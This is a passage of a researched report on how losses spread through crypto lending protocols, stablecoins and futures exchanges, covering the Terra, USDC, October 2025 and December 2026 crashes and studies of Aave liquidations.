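By then, two accounts had deposited 230 million LUNA and borrowed about $13.5 million against it, according to Venus's first statement, quoted in The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol* (2022). The loans looked safe because Venus counted the tokens as $24.6 million of collateral, at $0.107 each, but at $0.01 each they were worth $2.3 million. Someone who bought 1,000 LUNA for $10 could pledge them as $107 of collateral and, at the same ratio of debt to collateral, borrow about $59 in sound assets.

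Venus later put the shortfall at about $14.2 million and said it would cover it in full over time from a $15 million risk fund. Blizz Finance, a smaller lending protocol on the Avalanche blockchain, lost nearly everything in the same way and closed. The Record puts Blizz's loss at more than $8.3 million, while DefiLlama's *LUNA Collapse in May 2022* puts it at $6 million. Blizz said in its closing statement that $1.5 million of LUNA had made up 25% of its holdings, which fits the lower figure.

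A group of keyholders at Venus could pause the protocol immediately, but Blizz had a timelock, a compulsory waiting period before changes take effect. Rekt's *Blizz Finance, Venus Protocol* blames the timelock for Blizz's failure to react in time. MakerDAO's voters had run into the same problem with their 24-hour delay in 2020.

Both protocols blamed Chainlink for the frozen feed. Chainlink replied that the breaker had worked automatically and that it had reminded users of affected feeds to pause. An older copy of Chainlink's documentation warns that the limits do not stop an application from reading the last price, but DefiLlama notes that the oldest archived version, from November 2021, lacked the suggested steps for reducing the risk. Both sides contributed to the failure. The feed's designers froze the price without stopping the loans that depended on it, and Venus did not check whether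 the price was still moving. A working feed would have ended borrowing against LUNA at the frozen price, though it might not have prevented every loss because LUNA was falling so fast.

Venus reopened in stages. It planned to start with all its price feeds off, which would block borrowing and liquidations but allow repayments, and to restore most feeds 12 hours later. It now compares prices from several sources, according to an audit by OpenZeppelin. Chainlink's *Data Feeds API Reference* says that most feeds no longer use the preset limits and advises developers to consider building their own circuit breakers. Some lenders nevertheless chose fixed-price oracles for other coins, and similar losses followed in 2025 and 2026.

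### Losses that spread through contracts

Terra's collapse also affected staked ether, a token that the protocol Lido issues to people who lock up ether to help secure Ethereum. One ether backed each token, as Fortune (2022) reported, but holders could not redeem their tokens until after a planned upgrade to Ethereum. Anyone who needed ether sooner had to sell the token, usually in a pool on Curve.

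Anchor accepted a version of staked ether as collateral. Between 7 and 16 May, its users moved about 616,000 of these tokens back to Ethereum, mostly because they feared that Terra would fail and trap the tokens. Nansen found that traders sold a net 169,000 staked ether on automated exchanges in that period. The Curve pool shrank from $4.08 billion to $1.91 billion in three days. The crypto lender Celsius and the hedge fund Three Arrows Capital withdrew almost $800 million of that on 12 May.

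The discount was dangerous because of loans on Aave. Some users had pledged staked ether as collateral to borrow ether, bought more staked ether with it and repeated the process. A large enough discount would trigger liquidation. Many sold staked ether to reduce their debts, which widened the discount. Lido tried to ease the pressure by paying people to put staked ether into a second Curve pool. This gave some borrowers time to get out, but the main pool didn't recover. Staked ether fell from about 0.98 ether in early June to 0.94 on 11 June. Unlike UST, it was still fully backed, so holders who could wait faced much less risk.

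Bridges, the contracts that move tokens between blockchains, were another route for contagion. Badev and Watsky compared 44 blockchains and found that each bridge a blockchain shared with Terra lowered its chance of gaining market share by about 40%. The effect built up over six weeks, so even links made by contracts did not always spread the damage quickly. With so few blockchains, the result could partly reflect other differences between them.

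### Losses that spread through loans between firms

Celsius took deposits from the public and chose where to invest them. It had put about $935 million into UST and Anchor, according to the Chicago Fed's *A Retrospective on the Crypto Runs of 2022* (2023). Its customers withdrew 20% of their funds between 9 and 20 May, and another 10% over four days in June. Celsius held much of its remaining money in staked ether, which it could not sell in bulk without a heavy loss. It stopped withdrawals on 12 June.

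Celsius kept paying its debts to automated protocols, though. By 22 June it had repaid loans and added collateral, and its Aave position had a health ratio of 1.88, well above the liquidation threshold. Liquidators could have acted as soon as the loan became unsafe, while customers had to wait for a bankruptcy court.

Three Arrows lost money on UST and other investments, then sold its staked ether at a discount in mid-June. It owed about $2.4 billion to the lender Genesis, $1 billion to BlockFi, nearly $700 million to Voyager Digital and $75 million to Celsius. People at these firms decided to make the loans, and Voyager and Celsius had not asked for collateral. Their customers could not see the loans on a public ledger, and many were surprised to learn of them later. On the day Celsius stopped withdrawals, Voyager's customers began a run, and they took out 39% of their funds in three weeks.

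Voyager filed for bankruptcy on 5 July and Celsius on 13 July, owing money to about 1.5 million customers between them. BlockFi survived until November with support from the exchange FTX, and failed soon after FTX did. Genesis lasted until January 2023 with help from its parent company. Managers could negotiate rescues and postpone the losses for months, whereas Venus had less than six hours between the frozen price and its shutdown.

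## USDC, March 2023: a bank failure reaches automated contracts

Unlike Terra's UST, the stablecoin USDC had full reserves. Its issuer, Circle, held about $40 billion in bank deposits, US government debt and similar assets, and redeemed the coin for dollars. USDC still fell below 90 cents on 11 March 2023, after a bank holding some of those deposits failed. Over the weekend the fall spread to DAI and to two smaller stablecoins that had no money at that bank.

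### A weekend without redemptions

Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, and regulators closed it on the morning of Friday 10 March. At about 10 p.m. New York time that day, Circle announced that it could not withdraw $3.3 billion, about 8% of USDC's reserves, from the bank. The deposits were uninsured. Circle had little capital to cover such a loss, as Du, Sonawane and Watsky (2025) point out in the Federal Reserve staff note *In the Shadow of Bank Runs*. Its equity at the end of 2023 was $0.34 billion, about a tenth of the sum at risk.

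Redemptions jumped once the bank closed and peaked shortly before Circle's announcement. They then nearly stopped, because Circle needed American banks to pay out dollars and the banks were shut until Monday. Holders who still wanted to get out had to sell their USDC to someone else. The price fell as low as 86 cents, according to Du and colleagues. *Aave resilient through USDC volatility* (2023), by Gauntlet, a firm that advised Aave on risk, gives a low of around 88 cents at 08:00 UTC on Saturday.

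Both figures are lower than the bank's failure alone could justify. If Circle had recovered nothing from Silicon Valley Bank and added no money of its own, the remaining reserves would have covered about 92 cents per coin. Some sellers may have feared for the rest of Circle's deposits, since six banks together held about a quarter of the reserves. Others may have accepted a discount to get out before Monday.

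A bank can slow a run by closing, but USDC holders could keep trading with one another. Hourly trading volume rose to nearly $2 billion on 11 March. Most of that weekend's trading took place on automated exchanges, although company-run exchanges usually handle more.

### How the swap module pulled down DAI

MakerDAO had accepted USDC since 2020 to ease shortages of DAI. By 2023 it also ran a contract called the Peg Stability Module, which exchanged one USDC for one newly created DAI, or the reverse. In normal times this kept DAI close to a dollar. If DAI rose to $1.01, traders could swap USDC for DAI and sell it for a profit of one cent per coin, and their selling brought the price back down.

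The module swapped USDC for DAI at the same rate whatever USDC was worth. Suppose USDC trades at $0.90 and DAI at $0.97. A trader can buy a million USDC for $900,000, swap them for a million DAI and sell those for $970,000. Such trades support the price of USDC and lower the price of DAI, and they stay profitable until the two prices meet. Many exchanges used software that searched for the best price for people selling USDC, and activity in the module rose along with trading elsewhere.

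The only safeguard was a limit of 950 million USDC a day, which traders reached on Friday and again on Saturday, soon after the module reopened. Du and colleagues found that the prices of USDC and DAI fell together while the module was open. After the first limit closed it, USDC kept falling and a gap opened between the two prices, then disappeared when swaps resumed. This pattern is the best evidence that the module caused the fall in DAI. The prices stayed close even after the module hit its limit again, possibly because traders by then expected it to reopen.

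Loan repayments also help defend DAI's price. When DAI trades below a dollar, borrowers can buy it at a discount and repay their loans, which removes it from circulation. This defense was too weak that weekend because the module created far more DAI than borrowers repaid.

The module also absorbed USDC that holders would otherwise have sold on the market, and Du and colleagues conclude that USDC would have fallen further without it. But this weakened DAI's backing. The module took in roughly a billion USDC on each of the two days, and at $0.88 those coins were worth about $240 million less than the DAI created against them. That gap was more than 40 times MakerDAO's shortfall in March 2020. DAI as a whole stayed fully backed because its ordinary loans had extra collateral behind them, but a longer crisis could have put that in doubt.

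MakerDAO had similar modules for two other stablecoins, USDP, issued by Paxos, and GUSD, issued by Gemini. Traders bought DAI at a discount, swapped it one for one for these coins and sold them. They took more than 400 million USDP, over half of the supply, and its price fell to about 91 cents. GUSD fell to about 96 cents. Neither issuer could have prevented this by managing its reserves better, since MakerDAO had created the link. People looking for safety bought USDT, the largest stablecoin, and pushed its price slightly above a dollar.

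### How exchange pools lost their sounder coins

USDC holders could also sell through exchange pools on Curve and similar services, at close to full price until a pool had almost run out of its other coin. Li and Xu give the formula for Curve's pools. With a setting they use as an example, a pool that starts with 50 million USDC and 50 million USDT would hold about 94 million USDC and 7 million USDT by the time its price for USDC fell to $0.88. Sellers would have taken out 43 million USDT, an average of 98 cents for each USDC, with early sellers getting more than that.

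The people who funded such a pool, called liquidity providers, would then hold assets worth about 10.5% less than at the start. That is almost as much as the 12% they would have lost by holding only USDC, even though half of their money began in a sounder coin. If they waited until USDC returned to a dollar, traders would rebalance the pool and the loss would disappear. Those who withdrew during the crisis and sold their USDC made the loss permanent. Bankless' *Stablecoin pandemonium*, an article in the crypto press, reported that liquidity providers were fleeing USDC.

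### The spread in Ethereum's transaction records

In *Tracing Stablecoin Contagion during the USDC Depeg after the Silicon Valley Bank Collapse*, Sankaewtong, Kitzler and colleagues (2026) studied how people moved their money, using Ethereum transfers of eight tokens from 1 March to 30 April 2023. Four of the tokens were USDC and three coins linked to it: DAI, USDP and FRAX, a stablecoin partly backed by USDC. The others were the dollar coins USDT and BUSD, and tradable versions of bitcoin and ether.

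They first measured whether activity in different tokens rose and fell together. For each token *a*, they converted the hourly number of transfers into a position in a cycle, φ, and combined the positions of all *K* tokens:

*r*(*t*) = | (1/*K*) × Σ exp(*i*φₐ(*t*)) |

The result is 1 if every token is at the same point in its cycle and close to 0 if the cycles are unrelated. It was high even in normal weeks, because people trade more at certain hours, but during 9–13 March it reached one of its highest values that month. The rise remained when the researchers left out selected tokens. It is equally consistent with contagion between coins and with a common shock, since holders of every coin were reacting to the same news.

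The researchers compared daily changes in each token's activity with changes in its price on the same day and the three days before. When USDC and the coins linked to it lost value, more accounts became active and made more transfers. For USDT and the bitcoin and ether tokens, mostly the sums transferred grew, without a similar jump in the number of transfers. They found no link between BUSD's activity and its price.

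The study also followed 1,359 accounts that used USDC around the time of the crisis, labeling each one daily by the token it used most. Its estimates imply that a ten-cent fall in USDC was associated with about 93 more accounts switching from USDC to USDT the next day. Some accounts switched from USDT to USDC on the day of a fall, perhaps to buy it cheaply. The researchers found no such link for moves from USDC into ether or inactivity, so these users seem to have wanted to switch dollar stablecoins rather than leave crypto.

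These results are associations, and they leave out redemptions at Circle and trades on company-run exchanges. The acute phase lasted only about three days, too short for daily figures to show which coin moved first. The hourly prices around the module's limit are stronger evidence of how the fall reached DAI.

### Aave's losses from liquidating too low

Aave's oracle followed the market price of USDC down, and its contracts treated the fall as a real loss of collateral. Most of the damage came from a setting that raised the liquidation threshold to 97.5% for loans between coins that should have nearly the same value.

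Suppose a borrower pledges 100,000 USDC and borrows 95,000 USDT. The loan becomes unsafe when USDC falls below about $0.974. Below about $0.96, the collateral no longer covers the debt plus a 1% liquidation bonus. Liquidators therefore have only a 1.5-cent range in which to act without leaving a loss. Gauntlet found that USDC passed through this range too quickly for liquidations to help. It also suggested that some bots were poorly configured because their operators had regarded USDC as safe.

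If liquidators take all the collateral at $0.90, they repay 89,109 USDT and leave 5,891 unpaid. Had they done nothing, the collateral would again have covered the whole debt once USDC returned to a dollar. The lenders' loss on this loan depends on where the price ends up:

| | USDC returns to $1 | USDC stays at $0.90 | USDC falls to $0.80 for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidators take the collateral at $0.90 | $5,891 | $5,891 | $5,891 |
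| Nobody liquidates the loan | $0 | $5,000 | $15,000 |

Aave's actual losses followed the first column. Bad debt began to appear at about 21:00 UTC on Saturday, 13 hours after USDC's low. By then the price had steadied below a dollar, and liquidators could again sell the USDC they seized. Repeated liquidations drained the accounts over the next day. Aave had about $300,000 of bad debt in the end, including $280,000 in its market on the Avalanche blockchain. Bankless's figure of about $800,000 also includes Compound.

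At 09:19 UTC on Saturday, before any of these losses, Gauntlet had recommended pausing Aave. It later estimated that a pause from Friday to Monday would have cost about $23,000 in lost revenue. That figure leaves out the main argument against a pause, which is that it would also have stopped liquidations of all other collateral. Chaos Labs, another of Aave's risk advisers, explains in *USDC Depeg* that it recommended against a pause because it considered bad debt on other assets the larger danger. USDC had also begun to recover by the time of its analysis.

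The keyholders who could pause Aave took the smaller step of freezing five stablecoins on Avalanche at about 13:00 UTC. The freeze stopped new loans, which protected lenders against people who might pledge falling USDC to borrow sounder coins, but it let the liquidations that caused the bad debt continue. Where the contracts allowed it, a pause limited to loans backed by USDC would have avoided most of the conflict between the two advisers. Gauntlet suggested something similar to Venus, which was to block liquidations of accounts that had supplied USDC if the coin fell below $0.87.

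A lending protocol that valued USDC at a fixed $1 would have had no such liquidations, and its existing loans would have recovered with the peg. But at the same 97.5% limit, someone could have bought USDC at $0.88 and borrowed up to about $0.97 against it, much as two accounts had done with LUNA on Venus. If USDC had not recovered, the lenders would have borne the loss. MakerDAO took much the same risk on a larger scale when its module accepted nearly two billion USDC at full value. DAI holders who did not sell during the fall had no lasting loss because the peg returned.

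### What ended the run

Several private measures failed to restore the peg. When Circle's redemptions stopped, holders sold on exchanges instead. Coinbase paused conversions between USDC and dollars, which made MakerDAO's module a more attractive way out of USDC. On Saturday, Circle promised to cover any shortfall, with outside capital if necessary. The promise supported the price somewhat, but USDC stayed below a dollar.

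On Saturday morning, MakerDAO members proposed cutting the module's daily limit from 950 million to 250 million USDC and charging a 1% fee. The vote passed in just over two hours, but a compulsory delay, which had doubled to 48 hours since the crash of 2020, kept the changes from taking effect until Monday, when most of the turmoil was over. Until then, only the limit set before the crisis slowed the swaps. The lower limit would have protected DAI's backing but also pushed more USDC onto the market.

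At 22:15 UTC on Sunday, the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation announced that all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors would get their money back. USDC was above 99 cents within about two hours. The guarantee covered Circle's deposits rather than USDC itself, but it removed the doubt about the $3.3 billion Circle held at the bank. The price returned to a dollar on Monday, when Circle resumed redemptions. By Wednesday, Circle had paid out $3.8 billion.

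The timing shows that the guarantee stopped the run, and the resumed redemptions completed the recovery. It is less clear what would have happened without the guarantee, but Circle might have had to sell government debt quickly during a banking crisis, which could have spread the trouble back to ordinary markets. Even with it, Circle's cash at American banks fell from $11.5 billion on 6 March to $3.7 billion at the end of the month.

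### A frozen Sky lending pool in 2026

MakerDAO's successor, Sky, rebranded DAI as USDS, which had a market value of $9.1 billion in October 2025. In autumn 2026, savers could not withdraw from a Sky pool that lends their USDS to people who pledge SKY, the protocol's own token. Wise (2026), in *Wallet tied to Sky founder borrowed $1M days before his company collapsed*, reported that the pool's withdrawable cash effectively ran out on 31 October. One wallet, which the article links to Sky's founder, owed more than $76 million, about half of the pool's loans, and had made no repayments.

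The pool was offering 13.6% a year to attract deposits, but it still could not meet the demand for withdrawals. On 23 November the founder repaid $3 million, and lenders withdrew all of it in 24 seconds (Wise, 2026, *USDS stakers drain Sky liquidity pool in 24 seconds*). The other lenders had to wait for another repayment or deposit. The shortage affected one lending pool and was not a depeg of USDS. The swap module had offered USDC holders a fixed price up to a known daily limit, whereas lenders in this pool could withdraw only if they reached the cash before others did.

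## October 2025 and December 2026: forced selling across the whole market

In October 2025 and December 2026, bad news lowered the price of nearly every crypto asset at once, and exchanges closed billions of dollars of bets that people had made with borrowed money. Both crashes were common shocks, unlike the runs on UST and USDC, which each began with doubts about one coin. Most of the forced selling took place on futures exchanges rather than in lending contracts.

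The usual instrument was the perpetual future, a contract that lets a trader gain or lose as if they held an asset while putting up only part of its value as collateral. Unlike ordinary futures, it has no end date. A "long" position profits when the price rises and a "short" position when it falls. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) reports that company-run exchanges handled about $58.5 trillion of these trades in 2024, more than three times their trade in the coins themselves.

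With leverage of 10 times, a trader who puts up $1,000 as collateral controls a $10,000 position, and a 10% fall wipes out the $1,000. The exchange tries to close the position a little earlier, say after a 9% fall, while the collateral still covers the loss. Some exchanges offer leverage of up to 125 times, at which a 0.8% fall wipes out the collateral.

### The crash of 10 October 2025

On 10 October 2025, the US administration unexpectedly announced large tariffs on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell 18% from its record high, and exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of leveraged positions within 24 hours, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, a legal commentary, puts the total at $19.3 billion and the number of liquidated accounts at at least 1.6 million.

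The $19.3 billion is the total size of the positions that exchanges closed, although SKrypto describes it as value destroyed. A trader who loses $1,000 in collateral at ten times leverage adds $10,000 to the total. If leverage averaged ten times, the collateral behind the closed positions would have been about $1.9 billion.

The forced selling happened so fast that few traders could have added collateral in time without automation. On Hyperliquid, the exchange that publishes every trade, the steepest hour of the fall ended at 20:50 UTC. Garcia Seuma found that 88% of the forced selling after that point came within 30 minutes, and almost 97% within an hour.

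### A dollar coin at 67 cents on one exchange

Some traders on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, had an additional problem because they had pledged USDe, a dollar stablecoin issued by Ethena, as collateral. During the crash, USDe fell to $0.67 on Binance but stayed within 0.3% of a dollar on the automated exchanges Curve and Uniswap, according to SKrypto. Binance valued the collateral using only prices from its own market, so it treated the local drop as a real loss.

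Suppose a trader has pledged 100,000 USDe, and the exchange requires at least $75,000 of collateral for their positions. If the exchange prices USDe at $0.67, the coins count as $67,000 and it starts closing the positions, even if they have lost nothing and the trader could sell the coins on Curve for nearly $100,000.

Anyone able to buy USDe at $0.67 on Binance and sell it on Curve would have made almost 50%. Such a large gap suggests few traders could move money between the two exchanges fast enough. SKrypto also points out that crypto market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, have no duty to keep trading in a crash, and many stopped.

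A price drawn from several exchanges would probably have prevented most of these liquidations. An oracle that took the middle of three prices, $0.67, $0.997 and $0.998, would have reported $0.997. A better average would not have helped Aave with USDC in 2023, because the coin was trading below a dollar everywhere.

It is unclear how much of the $19.3 billion in liquidations the USDe price caused. SKrypto blames Binance's price source for a significant part of the liquidations on that exchange but gives no figure. Outsiders cannot easily check, because Binance has stopped publishing its record of individual liquidations, as *Where does the criticality live?* notes. Binance later paid $283 million in reimbursements. The faulty price cannot explain the whole crash, because traders on Hyperliquid, who mostly pledged USDC, also suffered mass liquidations.

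### Closing winning positions to cover losing ones

An exchange pays the winning side of a perpetual future out of the losing side's collateral. If the price drops too fast, that collateral runs out, and the exchange first draws on an insurance fund. If the fund isn't enough, the exchange can use auto-deleveraging, which means closing winning positions early to cover the losing ones.

Suppose Alice goes long on 10 ether at $4,000 each, with $4,000 of collateral and leverage of 10. Bob takes the matching short position. The price then drops 12% to $3,520 before the exchange can close Alice's position. She has lost $4,800, $800 more than her collateral, and Bob is owed $4,800. The exchange closes both positions at $3,600, the price at which Alice's collateral is exactly used up. Bob receives $4,000 instead of $4,800, and the exchange remains solvent.

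Bob also loses his position. He may have gone short only to protect 10 ether he owned, so that a gain on the future would offset any loss on the coins. If the price falls from $3,520 to $3,200, he now loses another $3,200 on his coins with no gain to offset it. SKrypto warns that closing one half of a hedge this way can lead to the liquidation of the rest of a trader's portfolio.

A traditional clearing house can take days to allocate losses and can settle disputes in court. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains that crypto exchanges often cannot recover money later from a trader they know only by an address, so they have to restore solvency immediately by a fixed rule. In 2015, the exchange Huobi introduced auto-deleveraging, a rule for closing winning traders' positions. Exchanges that handle well over 95% of trading now rank those traders by profit multiplied by leverage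 to choose whose positions to close.

On 10 October, several exchanges, including Binance and Hyperliquid, used auto-deleveraging at the same time. Hyperliquid closed about $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) examines the busiest five minutes, from 21:16 to 21:21 UTC. An early wave mainly affected smaller tokens such as HYPE, PUMP and FARTCOIN, while a later, larger one mainly affected ether, solana, bitcoin and XRP. Prices across the exchange were falling together, and coins with few buyers tend to fall fastest, so this order may not mean that trouble spread from small coins to large ones.

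### Did auto-deleveraging help?

Matching Alice's position with Bob's probably slowed the fall, because an exchange that does this does not have to sell anything on the open market. In the worst minute, 21:19 UTC, Hyperliquid had to close $641 million of long positions. Its backstop fund took $576 million of that, and $64 million reached the market. Without the backstop, forced sales on the market in that minute could have been ten times as large. Garcia Seuma predicts that feedback would be stronger on exchanges without a backstop, but his measurements cover only Hyperliquid.

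Auto-deleveraging also removes future buyers, which partly offsets this effect. Bob would eventually have had to buy 10 ether to close his short position, and a short seller who takes profits during a crash helps support the price.

Chitra, who works at the risk adviser Gauntlet, estimates that losing traders on Hyperliquid owed about $100 million more than they had. Hyperliquid took $45–52 million more from winning traders than it needed to cover this, spread over 19,337 accounts. Chitra's comparison suggests that Binance overused auto-deleveraging by much more, although Binance does not publish account-level data.

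The ranking rule also concentrates the cost on a few people. Suppose two traders have profits of $4,800 and $4,700, and the exchange needs $800. A queue can take the full $800 from whoever ranks first and nothing from the other. A proportional rule takes $404 from one and $396 from the other. Chitra proves that, under some technical conditions, only the proportional rule meets three tests of fairness:

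- A trader with a larger profit beforehand still has a larger one afterwards.
- If all positions and losses double, each trader's share of the burden stays the same.
- Nobody can reduce their loss by splitting a position between several accounts.

Even a fair rule has to take the money from someone, and Chitra shows that an exchange cannot fully protect its solvency, its future revenue and its traders at once. The faster it restores solvency, the more it takes from its largest winners, who also tend to pay the most in fees. Losing traders also have a reason to take bigger risks if they know that winners will cover part of their losses.

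By the end of November 2025, outstanding positions on Hyperliquid were almost 50% lower than before the crash, while those on Binance had recovered. Some commentators blamed Hyperliquid's aggressive auto-deleveraging, but that explanation is doubtful because Binance seems to have used auto-deleveraging more heavily.

Auto-deleveraging seems to have limited the damage within Hyperliquid by keeping forced sales off the market. It also passed losses to traders who had bet correctly, and may have spread some of those losses to other exchanges by breaking traders' hedges. SKrypto doesn't estimate how many traders lost hedges, so this harm is hard to weigh against the benefit.

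### The encryption warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. They added that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. The AI company Anthropic said it had shared research with the government, according to ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026).

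Blockchains are especially exposed to such news because cryptography is their only proof of ownership. To spend bitcoin, the owner signs the payment with a secret number called a private key, and the network checks the signature against a matching public key. An attacker who could work out the private key from the public one could take the coins, and no bank could reverse the payment. Bitcoin, Ethereum and most other large blockchains use the same family of signatures, so someone who spreads their money over several blockchains, or holds stablecoins instead of bitcoin, still depends on much the same mathematics.

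The commentator Mark Moss stressed that the warning concerned these keys and not SHA-256, the function that bitcoin uses to link its blocks, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls as Quantum-Security Concerns Meet Leverage and Liquidity Strain* (2026). This did little to reassure investors, because a weakness in the keys would be enough to let someone steal bitcoin.

But nobody had shown that such a theft was possible. According to experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. In the earlier episodes, something had actually gone wrong, such as a price feed freezing or a bank failing. In December 2026, the market crashed because people feared that a shared dependency might stop working, although it was still working at the time.

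### Bitcoin from $61,000 to $43,000

The market was already weak. Bitcoin had lost almost 24% in November, when investors withdrew a record $6.2 billion from American funds that hold it. Its price recovered to $61,243 on 1 December, the day before the warnings.

The first large fall came on 3 December. Bitcoin dropped to about $50,700 and then rebounded toward $55,000, according to 01 Capital's *Bitcoin’s Security Scare Triggers a $3.6 Billion Liquidation Event* (2026), a news summary by an investment firm. The second began around 22:30 UTC on Friday 4 December, when the price fell about 10% in 30 minutes. Bitcoin reached $43,303 on 5 December, as Berkowitz reported in *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (2026). It was still trading near $43,137 at 00:39 UTC on 6 December.

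Reports of the liquidations cover different periods, some of which overlap. 01 Capital gives a total of $3.6 billion, including about $3.2 billion in long positions, for a 24-hour period reported on 4 December. EconoTimes' *Crypto Exchanges Liquidate $3.74 Billion in Fifth-Largest Event on Record* (2026) covers the 24 hours to 05:30 UTC on 5 December. If these two periods did not overlap, the combined total would be about $7.3 billion.

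| | October 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | US tariffs on Chinese imports | Warnings about encryption |
| Fall in bitcoin | 18% from its record high | 30% between 1 and 6 December |
| Highest 24-hour liquidations | About $19 billion | $3.74 billion |
| Traders or accounts liquidated | At least 1.6 million | More than 500,000 |

Bitcoin fell further in December 2026 than in October 2025, but exchanges liquidated only about a fifth as much in a day. Part of the difference comes from measuring positions in dollars. Bitcoin traded at up to about $122,700 around the October crash, roughly twice its price on 1 December 2026, so a position of the same number of coins was worth about half as much in December. Traders may also have used less leverage after a year of losses, and the December fall took several days, which gave them more time to add collateral or close their positions.

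Many people who had borrowed nothing also sold. *Bitcoin Realized Losses Hit $5 Billion in a Single Day* (Belov, 2026) reports Glassnode estimates that holders locked in losses of about $4 billion on 3 December and $5 billion on 4 December, the largest two-day total in Glassnode's records. These figures measure how far the sale price was below the price at which the coins had previously changed hands. They include voluntary sales and cannot be compared directly with liquidation figures, which measure the size of positions. Investors also traded $3.7 billion of shares in the largest American bitcoin fund in one hour.

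### Aave during the December crash

Falling prices also triggered liquidations in the lending contracts. At 00:23 UTC on 5 December, EconoTimes reported that liquidators had taken 31,636 ether, worth about $44.7 million, from three Aave borrowers within two hours. That was about 1% of the $3.74 billion that exchanges liquidated in a day, but it covers only those three borrowers.

The three larger loans with liquidation prices just below $1,396, backed by about $297 million of ether, were close to liquidation. Ether was trading at $1,403 at 05:49 UTC, and EconoTimes also recorded a price of $1,397 on Binance, about a dollar above the highest of these liquidation prices. If all three loans had reached their liquidation prices, the collateral at risk would have exceeded the $258 million liquidated in Aave's largest wave up to May 2025. The borrowers could still have prevented this by adding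 collateral or repaying.

As of 6 December, it was not clear what had happened to those three loans, how much Aave had liquidated in total, whether it had any bad debt, or how other lending protocols were affected. Firms that lend to crypto companies were demanding more collateral on the Friday night, according to Berkowitz. The resulting losses may take longer to appear, since Celsius and Genesis survived for weeks or months after Terra collapsed.

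Some Aave borrowers could have had thinner margins by then. *Narrowing price cushions leave Bitcoin loans vulnerable to 4.7% price dips* (Wright, 2026) describes a September proposal to let people borrow up to 81% of the value of their bitcoin. A borrower at the maximum would face liquidation after a 4.7% fall, compared with 6.4% under the existing limit. The drop on 4 December was larger than either.

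Lenders would have had more protection than borrowers. If someone had borrowed $81,000 against $100,000 of bitcoin under the proposed limit, a 10% fall would have left $90,000 of collateral, enough to cover the $85,050 needed for the debt and a 5% liquidation bonus.

### The case that liquidations do little harm to markets

The best evidence that Aave's liquidations do not spread far comes from the Bank of Canada study. Chiu and Danisman examined the ten largest waves between January 2023 and May 2025 and tested whether the tokens that liquidators seized lost value afterwards:

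price change relative to a benchmark = α + β × (value liquidated ÷ the token's market value) + adjustments for each wave and token

If forced sales pushed prices down, tokens with heavier liquidations should have done worse, and β would be negative. The researchers used two benchmarks: litecoin, which DeFi lenders do not accept as collateral, and an index of 30 large crypto assets. They measured price changes from the day of the liquidation to 20 days later and found no statistically significant effect. Prices fell on average for the first four to six days, but so did the benchmarks.

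This is good evidence that ordinary liquidations on Aave do not cause lasting damage to the tokens involved, but much weaker evidence about a crash like that of October 2025. The study's largest wave was about one seventy-fifth the size of the liquidations on the day of that crash. The study also used daily prices, which cannot show a fall that starts and ends within an hour, and most of the forced selling on Hyperliquid took place within an hour. If sales of ether lower every coin, including litecoin, comparing tokens with litecoin hides that shared damage. With only ten waves, even a moderate effect might not have been statistically significant.

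In the hour before each borrower's largest liquidation in the study, falling collateral prices accounted for 84% of the decline in the safety of their loans. A rise in the value of the borrowed assets accounted for 11%, interest for 4% and the borrowers' own trades for less than 1%. In the ten largest cases, falling collateral prices accounted for 97%. Most of these borrowers therefore reached liquidation because the market had moved against them, although the study does not separate the initial price fall from any further fall caused by other borrowers' liquidations.

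A few large borrowers accounted for much of the selling. Half of the liquidated value came from 15 users in the August 2024 wave and from only two in December 2024. Smaller loans usually failed first, and the large ones failed in the last two hours before the peak. A cascade would produce this order, but so would large borrowers keeping safer loans or defending them for longer.

Those borrowers lost 5–10% of the liquidated value in fees, and many also missed a later recovery in prices. Chiu and Danisman put the combined loss at 10–30%, but this assumes that borrowers would otherwise have sold at the highest price in the following days. Few people manage that, so the real loss was probably lower.

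Lenders lost nothing in these waves, but their safety margin shrank. Aave's insurance fund held about ten cents per dollar of deposits when the current version started in 2023, and about two cents by 2025.

### Contagion or leverage?

The evidence suggests that leverage contributed more to both crashes than contagion between contracts did. Someone who owned bitcoin without debt in October 2025 still had 82% of its record value after the fall. A trader who had bought at the top with ten times leverage would have lost everything before the fall was two-thirds complete. More than a million people had made similar bets, so a single piece of news was enough to close their positions on many exchanges at once.

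Later rounds of selling added little on Hyperliquid, so most of the forced selling there was a direct result of the first fall. But contagion did occur through Binance's price for USDe, auto-deleveraging and prices that exchanges share. Nobody has measured the combined effect of these links across the market.

In the seven crashes that Garcia Seuma compared, the amount of outstanding leverage beforehand did not predict how severe they were. That depended on the size of the shock, how many positions had liquidation prices in its path and how many buyers withdrew. On Binance, each dollar of bitcoin sales moved the price 1.2 to 3.5 times as much as usual. A highly leveraged market can survive a moderate fall if buyers stay, but becomes much more dangerous once they leave.

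Ordinary selling seems to have had a larger role in December 2026 than in October 2025. Bitcoin fell further with far fewer liquidations, and holders without debt had good reason to sell if they believed someone might soon be able to steal their coins. Leverage probably made the sharpest drops worse, as Moss argued, but no one has yet measured the feedback as Garcia Seuma did for October. The losses known so far on Aave are too small to have driven the fall.

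Automation mattered in both crashes mainly because it left people little time to respond. Traders had chosen their leverage days or weeks earlier, but the exchanges used automated rules to determine when to close the positions and sometimes whose profits to take. A human broker could have given a customer until the next morning to find more money, at the risk of a larger loss if the price kept falling.

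## xUSD, USR and msUSD, 2025-2026: lending against coins at a price that no longer held

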